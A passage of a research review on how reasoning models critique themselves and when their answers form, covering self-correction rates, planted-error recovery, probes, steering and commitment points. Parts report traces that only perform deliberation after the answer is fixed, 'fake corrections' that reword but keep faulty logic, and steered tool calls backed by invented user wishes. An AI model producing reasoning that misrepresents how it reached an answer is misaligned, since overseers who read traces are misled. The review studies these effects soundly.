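Kim and colleagues attribute more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage to the social behaviours as a group, but their statistical estimates for each behaviour offer little evidence that conflict helps. Each extra conflict is associated with about 0.6 percentage points lower accuracy, as is each extra shift of perspective. Each extra question and answer is associated with a 0.9-point rise, and each extra positive remark (nearly all of these are agreement) with a 2-point rise. If we multiply these figures by how much more often reasoning models show each behaviour, agreement contributes about 8 points and conflict takes away nearly 2.

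A model is likely to write "Yes, that works" once it has found the right answer and to keep objecting while it is stuck, so this pattern doesn't mean that agreement helps and conflict hurts. Observing traces can't separate cause from effect here, so Kim and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment.

In the first, they steered a model's activations, as Ward and colleagues had. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They chose a feature that is active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and added it at every token to a small model distilled from R1. On 1,024 problems from Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues had used, adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. All four conversational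 behaviours also increased when they added the feature and decreased when they subtracted it.

Because the researchers controlled the feature and kept the problems the same, problem difficulty can't explain the gain. Randomly chosen features helped much less, so not just any disturbance to the model would have helped as much. But random conversational features beat random non-conversational ones by only about 4 points, so a conversational style in general seems to account for a small part of the 28-point gain.

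The added feature also changed behaviours other than conflict. The model checked its results almost six more times per trace and backtracked more. In one example, it had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the added feature, it wrote a few lines, used numbers it didn't have, and gave an invalid answer. With the feature, it tried combinations until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77), then checked the sum. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared behaviours, but not when they compared accuracy, so a longer search could explain much of the improvement.

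The second kind of experiment involved training. Kim and colleagues first gave Qwen-2.5-3B 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, with the same kinds of reward as R1-Zero, and questions and conflicts became more frequent in its reasoning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with two copies of the model that had first been trained on 500 worked solutions. One copy was trained on dialogues between two to four characters, and the other on monologues that solved the same problems correctly.

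After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version solved about 38% of problems and the monologue version 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores at step 150 were 40% and 18%. The paper's main text says that the dialogue versions end up more accurate, but a figure caption says that both versions eventually converge. The safer conclusion is that the dialogue versions learn faster.

The dialogues also differed from the monologues in content. In one dialogue, a character rejects the pair 2 and 7, wrongly claiming that they share a factor, and another character corrects the mistake. The matching monologue contains no such mistake or correction. Training on the dialogues therefore exposes a model to examples of errors and corrections, which may be what helps. In a further test, training on Countdown dialogues sped up later learning on a different task, judging whether political claims were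 true. That test had no monologue version, so it can't show that the dialogue format was responsible.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the society-of-thought idea. Pushing a small model toward a questioning style can make it search and check more, and dialogue examples can help it learn a number game faster. None of the experiments varied the amount of conflict while holding checking and length constant, so they don't show that conflict itself improves accuracy.

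### Telling self-critique from ordinary problem solving

The answer depends on which passages count as self-critique. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define it strictly in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They split traces at line breaks and use GPT-5 to label each step. A step is reflective only if the model refers explicitly to its own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it, as in "this approach might be wrong". Calculating, applying a formula and explaining the problem don't count.

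They then divide the reflective steps by purpose. In a "rethink", the model changes its strategy or drops an assumption. In a "recheck", it tests an existing result and usually just confirms it. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflective steps, depending on the problem set.

Long and colleagues found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of the trace across four open reasoning models. The share was highest on MATH-500, the easiest of their maths sets, which also included the AIME. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that R1 argues with itself more on harder problems, because they counted events per trace rather than the share of steps. A long trace on a hard problem can contain more self-critique in total even if a smaller share of its steps is reflective.

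The boundary also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues adopted Gandhi and colleagues' definition of verification, which covers any explicit comparison of a result with the target, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". But trying combinations and comparing the results with the target is how one plays Countdown, so the same sentence can be both self-critique and ordinary problem solving.

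Counting words such as "wait" and "but" takes fewer resources than using a judge, but it doesn't show how the words are used. In R1's round-table trace, "Wait" opens both cycle 13, which repeats an old calculation, and cycle 20, which tries a new one. "Alternatively" opens both a new approach that R1 follows to the end and an idea it drops at once. In the chemistry trace, R1's important objection, that the ring is not aromatic, begins without any such word.

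Like the "aha moment" trace, the trace about rewriting a sentence contains a "Wait" with no visible error before it. After the proposed rewrite "I hurled my hatred into the blazing fire," R1 wrote "Wait, that's not a word," though every word in the rewrite is English. The judge still recorded a conflict, a disagreement and a backtrack.

AI judges read the context, but they can make the same mistake. In one chemistry passage, R1 mostly recalls facts about sodium iodide and uses the word "but" six times. The judge counted five conflicts in the passage but found no disagreement when it applied the sociologists' scheme.

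## Does self-critique correct errors?

Self-critique can repair a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *p*. Critique repairs a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − *p* of the total, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *ph*

The table shows this calculation for a model that corrects one wrong answer in five (*c* = 0.2) and changes one right answer in twenty to a wrong one (*h* = 0.05).

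| First answers right | Points gained by repair | Points lost by spoiling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| 60% | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

Self-critique leaves accuracy unchanged when *p* = *c*/(*c* + *h*), which is 0.8 here. At the same values of *c* and *h*, it therefore raises the accuracy of a model that starts below 80% and lowers it for one that starts above. If a model is right 95% of the time and corrects one in five of its errors, self-critique improves its accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about 1% of the right answers.

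Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their errors, because the errors they still make are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with only 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set the problem up wrongly. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds of reflection, while DeepSeek stopped improving after one round, when it had corrected 20%.

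Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the calculation to repeated rounds. If *c* and *h* stay the same, accuracy moves towards *c*/(*c* + *h*) wherever it starts, and the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − *c* − *h* each round. With the rates in the table, a model that starts at 40% goes to 50%, then 57.5%, then 63%, and approaches 80%. A model that starts at 95% falls towards the same 80%. They tested eight ordinary models by repeating the same questions for five rounds, and the measured accuracy followed the predicted curves closely. They don't claim that the theory covers long reasoning traces, where each new check can draw on all the earlier ones.

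Other researchers measure the same two rates under different names, among them *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) and *Correction and Corruption* (2026).

### Why a poor checker can still help

The formula above gives the model no chance to recover a correct answer once self-critique has changed it to a wrong one. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses a procedure in which the model checks each step as it goes and tries again whenever it rejects one.

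Say the model proposes a right step with probability *q*. Its checker rejects right steps at a rate *f* (false alarms) and accepts wrong steps at a rate *m* (misses). The model keeps trying until it accepts a step, and the chance that the accepted step is right is:

*q*(1 − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*m*]

This is greater than *q* exactly when *f* + *m* is less than 1, which is the core of their theorem. A checker that guesses at random has error rates that sum to 1, so any checker better than guessing raises accuracy.

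For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step problem correctly 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Now suppose a bad checker rejects 30% of right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones, and the model retries each rejected step until one is accepted. Each accepted step is then right with probability 0.63/0.68, or about 93%, and the model finishes correctly 47% of the time. It needs extra attempts because the checker rejects some right steps as well as wrong ones.

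The proof makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the model has unlimited computation, that every accepted step brings it exactly one step closer to an answer, that one accepted wrong step ruins the whole attempt, and that the error rates stay the same on every retry. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a language model, which can read its failed attempt and may well repeat it.

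Yu and colleagues tested self-checking in transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking helped as long as the model didn't reject too many correct steps. Reinforcement learning could make the models check more often, but it did little to reduce their checking errors. This fits Bangera and Gupta's result that RLVR raised a small model's accuracy without making the internal signs of a mistake clearer.

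### Asking an ordinary model to check its answer

In early work on self-correction, an ordinary model answered a question and a second prompt asked it to review the answer. Enthusiasm for this method fell after Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* in 2023. As Mirzaei recounts in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), they found that models often did worse after such a review if nobody told them whether the first answer was right. Many of the gains reported earlier came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop. This sets *h* to zero, because the model is never asked to revise a right answer, so every repair is a net gain.

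Later tests of prompted review have found the same weakness. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models without reasoning traces improved 233 answers and worsened 342 when they reviewed their work. In about 70% of the worsened answers, the main cause was that the model found a fault that wasn't there. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. This fits the formula, because on hard questions a model has fewer right answers to spoil and more wrong ones to fix.

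Even when self-critique does no harm, it uses tokens that could instead generate several independent answers, from which the user keeps the most common one. Mirzaei compared this voting method with methods that add planning, critique or debate, counting every token the model wrote. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 problems. In 36 comparisons at equal token counts, no method was reliably better than voting. The other method was reliably worse in ten comparisons, though only two of those results remain significant after a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons.

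One of the methods, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times:

| Model and problems | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the cost of Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

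In five of the six rows, three rounds of critique left accuracy unchanged. Either the model kept nearly all its answers, or it made as many new mistakes as corrections. Another method, Reflexion, retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged itself right on all 300 problems, so it never retried.

Mirzaei also tested judging separately from sampling by having the model write eight answers to each problem, then comparing the answer it picked as best with the most common one. The most common answer was right more often, by 5 to 17 points at the two smaller sizes and by 1 to 2 points at 7B, where the gap could be chance. The gap narrowed because the larger model picked the most common answer more often. When it picked a different answer and one of the two was right, the most common answer was still usually the right one, though there were few such cases.

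Results in programming are similar. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), 1.5B-parameter code models scored 6.1 points lower when they reflected on a failed program than when they started again without seeing it. At 7B the two approaches tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. A likely reason is that models that saw their own program tended to write nearly the same one again, so their retries weren't the fresh attempts that Yu and colleagues' theorem assumes.

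These results apply to small models that were not trained to write long traces. Mirzaei's runs also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which favours voting because a vote needs only some of its samples to finish. On the MATH-500 problems that every method completed, the 7B model's own selection scored 2.7 points higher than voting with the same amount of compute. Voting also requires answers that can be compared for equality, so it can't replace critique for essays.

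### What training changed

An ordinary model might fail to correct its mistakes because it can't recognise them or because it doesn't check for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these explanations by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continues.

Tsui calls the shortfall in the second case the self-correction blind spot:

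blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in a model's own text than for the same errors in a user's text. At that average, a model that corrects half of a user's errors would correct only about 18% of the same errors in its own text. The models often had the knowledge needed to correct their errors but didn't use it.

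Training data may explain the blind spot. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in eight datasets used to train models after pretraining. The median example had none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning traces. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 examples from one of those two sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

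Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3 recovered in 57% of cases without the added word and 90% with it, compared with 91% for the reasoning model R1. Like the base models that continued from a planted "Wait," these models already had much of the ability to correct themselves, and reasoning training made models use it unprompted.

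Reasoning models have little or no blind spot, meaning they correct their own mistakes about as often as a user's. On a set of errors taken from real model solutions, an 8B model distilled from R1 had almost no blind spot but recovered from only 49% of the errors, whether they were presented as its own or the user's.

Training also seems to help models find mistakes. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, asked models to locate the first wrong step in a faulty solution. Across five kinds of task, GPT-4 found it 17% to 62% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 64% to 92% of the time. In a closer comparison, between two versions of one Qwen3 model, the reasoning version scored 51% on word sorting and the ordinary version 3%, but both scored 76% on multistep arithmetic.

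Developers can also directly reward models for correcting their errors. *S²R* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to verify and correct their answers, and measures how often the models correct wrong answers and how often they change right answers to wrong ones.

### Recovery from planted errors

Reasoning models usually recover when their own traces are altered. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths problems that all nine had solved. They cut each trace at one of five points and altered it in one of seven ways, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its trace eight times. In most conditions, the majority of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least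 well.

The models often acknowledged errors explicitly as they recovered. After a false claim about multiples of nine, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of the sentences in a trace normally expressed doubt, but the share rose sharply after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt are central to recovery. They had another model paraphrase the trace so far, which kept its content but removed much of its hesitant tone. Doubt fell to about 7% of sentences, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. But in a follow-up test on logic problems, adding "Wait" after the damage helped models return to the question more than it helped them find errors. It raised recovery by up to 20 points when the trace had wandered onto an unrelated topic,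 but by about one point or less after a wrong step or a false fact.

Models sometimes recover from an error without correcting it in the trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started traces with an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case the error led to a conclusion of $20 at the end of the trace, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. Three models distilled from R1 did this on 55% to 78% of the altered GSM8K problems and corrected the error in the trace on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in the trace much more often, on 43% of the altered GSM8K problems and 82% of those from MATH-500.

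The R1 models might have memorised the answers or ignored the trace, but Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on newly written problems, and also when they hid the question so that the model had only the faulty trace. With the question hidden, the model could not have solved the problem afresh from the question. It could still have redone the faulty sum as it wrote its final answer, which would be a correction in the text, but outside the trace.

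### Errors the model makes itself

Planted errors are easier for a model to catch than its own. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the tested models could already solve, and a different model wrote the false steps. A model's own errors are, by definition, steps that it was likely enough to generate.

Natural recovery is much rarer. When Phan and colleagues left the traces unaltered, models reached a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the right final answer on at most 1.9% of problems. For the model with the highest rate, that was about 11% of the traces that had gone wrong. Tsui also showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, now placed in a user's message, and they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever those errors appeared.

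D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for spontaneous corrections in more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models, which they trained with GRPO on maths, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o flagged about 6.3% of the traces as abandoning one strategy for another. For the smallest model, 2.6% of the traces with such a shift reached the right answer, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

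That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the model shifted most often on the sliding-block puzzle, which it almost never solved. On maths alone the figures were 14% and 33%. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, those with a shift were about 8 points less accurate on maths, with no clear difference on crosswords. Like the conflicts that Kim and colleagues counted, shifts may result from a failing attempt rather than cause it. Still, sudden insights don't seem to drive accuracy, since traces with shifts did no better than those without.

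The same researchers then reran each problem with an added instruction to stop and reconsider, and accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong, so *c* and *h* were both about 23%. With the two rates about equal, accuracy rose only because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 66% accuracy would lose about 7 points. The second pass helped most where the model's word choices had been least certain, which is also where there were more wrong answers to correct.

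### Before and after the first candidate answer

A prompted review starts only after the model has finished an answer, while a reasoning model can check its work at any point in the trace. The checks a reasoning model makes after its first candidate answer achieve little.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often self-critique corrects errors in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using five sets of maths problems. An extractor model marked every candidate answer in 3,427 reasoning traces per model, and human checkers agreed with 94% of the marks they reviewed. The tokens after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

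A gain of a few percentage points can still matter. If a model's first candidates are right 80% of the time, a net gain of 3 percentage points reduces its errors by 15%. But the models used this effort poorly, writing more candidates on easy problems than on hard ones.

Some of this checking is unnecessary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, blocked the word "wait" wherever the model gave it a low probability, as models typically do in passages that only confirm earlier work. This made traces 8% to 19% shorter and hardly changed accuracy.

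Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative conclusion in *FoE* by comparing the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and on hard science questions. When the first solution was wrong, later ones corrected it in only 1% to 8% of cases. For every model and problem set, correct first solutions were replaced by wrong ones more often than wrong ones were corrected, by about two to one even in the most favorable case.

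Kang and colleagues found a small net gain, while Jiang and colleagues found a net loss. The difference may lie in what they compared. Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate with the model's final answer, and a model can write a faulty alternative solution but still submit its original answer.

Errors seem easier to fix early. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error. The model truly corrected the error 67% of the time during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later ones. In those later solutions, it mostly made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. The result covers only one model, and because the model was told there was an error, the 67% doesn't measure how often it would catch errors unaided.

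The repair-and-spoil formula doesn't cover checks made before the first candidate answer, because there is no earlier answer to compare with. The first candidate is only the first answer in the text, and probes can sometimes detect an answer before it is written. A model that makes a mistake in its third line and fixes it in its fourth gets its first answer right, and Kang and colleagues would not count that fix as reflection. Their figures therefore don't limit how much self-critique helps overall.

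A training experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that self-critique could also be useful as training data. They took correct reasoning traces, cut them off after the first through sixth candidate answers, and trained two ordinary models on equal numbers of tokens from each version. Training on the longest version gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They suspect that traces with more checking expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem. If so, passages that confirm an answer are useful for training the next model, even though they add little when a model writes them.

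## Is the decision made before, during or after the written reasoning?

In the workshop example, the model listed the clock times before it settled on 11:45. Suppose someone deleted that list and asked for the answer at once. If the model then went back to its earlier answer, 11:55, the list had helped produce 11:45. If it still answered 11:45, it had reached that answer some other way, and the list only recorded it.

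Deliberation gates a decision if changing the deliberation would change what the model answers or does. Gating is about cause and effect rather than honesty, since a trace can gate an answer and still omit something that influenced it, such as a hint in the question. Gating also comes in degrees. A model may lean towards one answer before it writes anything, and the trace may then confirm or overturn that lean.

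Researchers have three main tests for when a model settles on its answer. In a probe test, they record the model's activations at some point, such as the last token before the trace, and train a probe to predict the eventual answer from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer at that point. But the model may not be using that information, and the question alone may make the answer easy to guess.

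In a truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning trace short, add a phrase such as "the final answer is", and record what the model writes next. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. But a half-finished trace followed by a demand for an answer is unusual text, and that alone may change how the model behaves.

In an intervention test, researchers change the activations or the words of the trace and see whether the decision flips. This test comes closest to the definition of gating, as long as irrelevant changes of the same size don't flip the decision. But steering a model throughout its trace alters the reasoning and the decision together, so researchers can't tell from a flip which came first.

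### Tool calls that a probe can predict

A tool call is a request that a model writes for another program to carry out, such as a weather lookup. The model must first decide whether to make one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning models make this decision before they start to reason. It uses two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of prompts, When2Call and BFCL, in which a tool call is only sometimes appropriate.

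They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the last token before the trace, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the trace changed the decision or the early probe was wrong.

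Some of this success may come from the requests themselves. Each one lists the available tools, and if the list is empty, we can predict without looking inside the model that it won't call one.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then built a steering vector from activations just before the trace, as Ward and colleagues had done for backtracking. Adding the vector makes the model more likely to make a call, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

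| Model and requests | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it writes that the user may want the song, that the available tool is the volume control, and that the correct action is therefore to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these calls, the model had invented facts, default values or user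 wishes to support the call.

These results show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had made the decision before the trace began. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the vector could have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. Consistent with this, induced calls on When2Call rose to 62% when Qwen3-4B wrote a trace, but only to 29% when it answered directly. A longer text gives the vector more tokens to act on, and it also gives the model more room to reason its way to the call. Adding the vector only before the first reasoning token would better test whether the decision comes before the trace.

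### Answers that are ready but can still change

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar tests on five ordinary chat models, which wrote short reasoning because the prompt told them to. The models answered yes-or-no questions that required them to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, or draw conclusions from a few statements about the order of objects.

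Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses per task, first with an ellipsis and then with a version that GPT-5 had altered to imply the wrong answer. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, separate several things that the phrase "decided in advance" runs together:

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
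|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4%, 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social judgement | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8%, 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Ordering objects | 65.4%, 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

On the first two tasks, reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance. The probe was least successful on ordering objects, where written steps helped most. One would expect this pattern if the model works out the answer in the text only when it needs to.

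On the sport questions, the probe scored 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed about half of the answers, so a good probe score doesn't establish when the decision was made. On anachronisms, the model didn't need its reasoning, but a misleading version of it overturned 70% of the answers. By the definition of gating, the text could still control those decisions, even though the model's own text normally added nothing.

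Steering flipped many of the chat models' answers. Sometimes the model invented a premise in its reasoning, as when it called Lionel Messi a basketball player. Other times it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that contradicted them, as when it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." Such contradictions suggest that steering can affect the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. However, Cox and colleagues note that they also steered the tokens in which the model states its answer, so the vector may simply have biased the choice of those words.

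Cox and colleagues repeated the tests on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did considerably worse than on the chat models, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was again above 0.9, and steering changed hardly any answers. They suggest that reasoning models compute more of the answer in the trace. That is plausible, but GPT-OSS 20B passes each token through only some parts of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design called for a different technique. Steering may therefore have failed because the method doesn't suit the architecture, rather than because the model decides during the trace.

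### Easy recall and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tracked the answer through the whole reasoning trace in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions.

Boppana and colleagues predicted a model's final choice at each point in its reasoning trace in three ways. They trained a probe on the activations up to that point, they cut the trace there and forced an answer, and they used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether the text so far had reached an answer. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the reasoning model is writing as though the question were open when its answer is already available. The researchers call such text performative.

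On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantified this difference by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader gained accuracy over the trace. A gap near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did inside the model.

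| Model | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is strong for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Across versions of R1 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the answer to an MMLU question was generally readable earlier in the larger models, probably because they could recall more of the facts.

The probe's prediction settled at different points in two R1 traces. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave the final answer a probability above 90% from the first step, and this barely changed. When asked about the output of a line of Python 3, R1 first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probability the probe gave that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference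 between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

Doubt in the written reasoning was a fair sign of uncertainty inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence never fell below 90% in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU. Those traces contained about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. They write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. In some settings the doubt tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading, and in others it came first or was unrelated to the shift.

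If the answer is ready early, the rest of the trace should be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and taking the probe's answer. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The saving on GPQA-Diamond, the harder set, shows that a good part of the trace comes after the answer has formed even on harder questions.

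### The commitment point

The commitment point is the place in a trace after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located it by truncation. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, forced an answer, and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to its top choice. The commitment point is the sentence *i* with the largest rise:

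rise at sentence *i* = *pᵢ* − *pᵢ₋₁*

If the probabilities after successive sentences were 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.92 and 0.94, the model would have committed at the fourth sentence. Real traces often show a similar jump. In one of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no firm answer to its final one. Before that sentence, many traces contained one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. After it, confidence in the final answer stayed high, although the text still contained hedges and rechecks.

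The position of the commitment point depended mostly on the model. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 often committed after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty matters most, but Scalena and colleagues studied different cases. They discarded every trace that added little confidence or came from a question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

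Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment point, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50%, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the commitment point and 72% for changes after it.

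The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. When they damaged the later text, the model could still read the intact earlier text, but when they damaged the earlier text, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to notice the damage and recover. Heavy damage to the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so a model can evidently change its answer after the commitment point if the text gives it wrong figures. Without such damage it rarely does, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that passages after the first candidate answer seldom change it.

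Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the commitment point as the model writes, and stopping there cut traces by up to 55%, a figure from Gemma 4 on MATH-500. In that test, the probe missed the commitment point in a quarter of traces and fired too early in 16%. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, the fastest setting saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while a more cautious one saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Developers can build such rules into products, but the lost accuracy means that some of the text cut off must have mattered.

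Scalena and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. It measures what the model would answer if forced, and forcing an answer may make the model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. They also didn't test tasks in which a model uses tools or takes many actions, where there may be no single answer to commit to.

### A choice that becomes readable late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of invented group conversations and asked it to choose between speaking and staying silent. Speaking was the right choice at only about 13% of the decision points, such as when the group had accepted a wrong fact.

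Before the reasoning trace began, a probe of the model's activations predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the trace, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision directly. A similar probe predicted that version's choice from activations at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, which shows that this kind of probe could detect an early decision when there was one.

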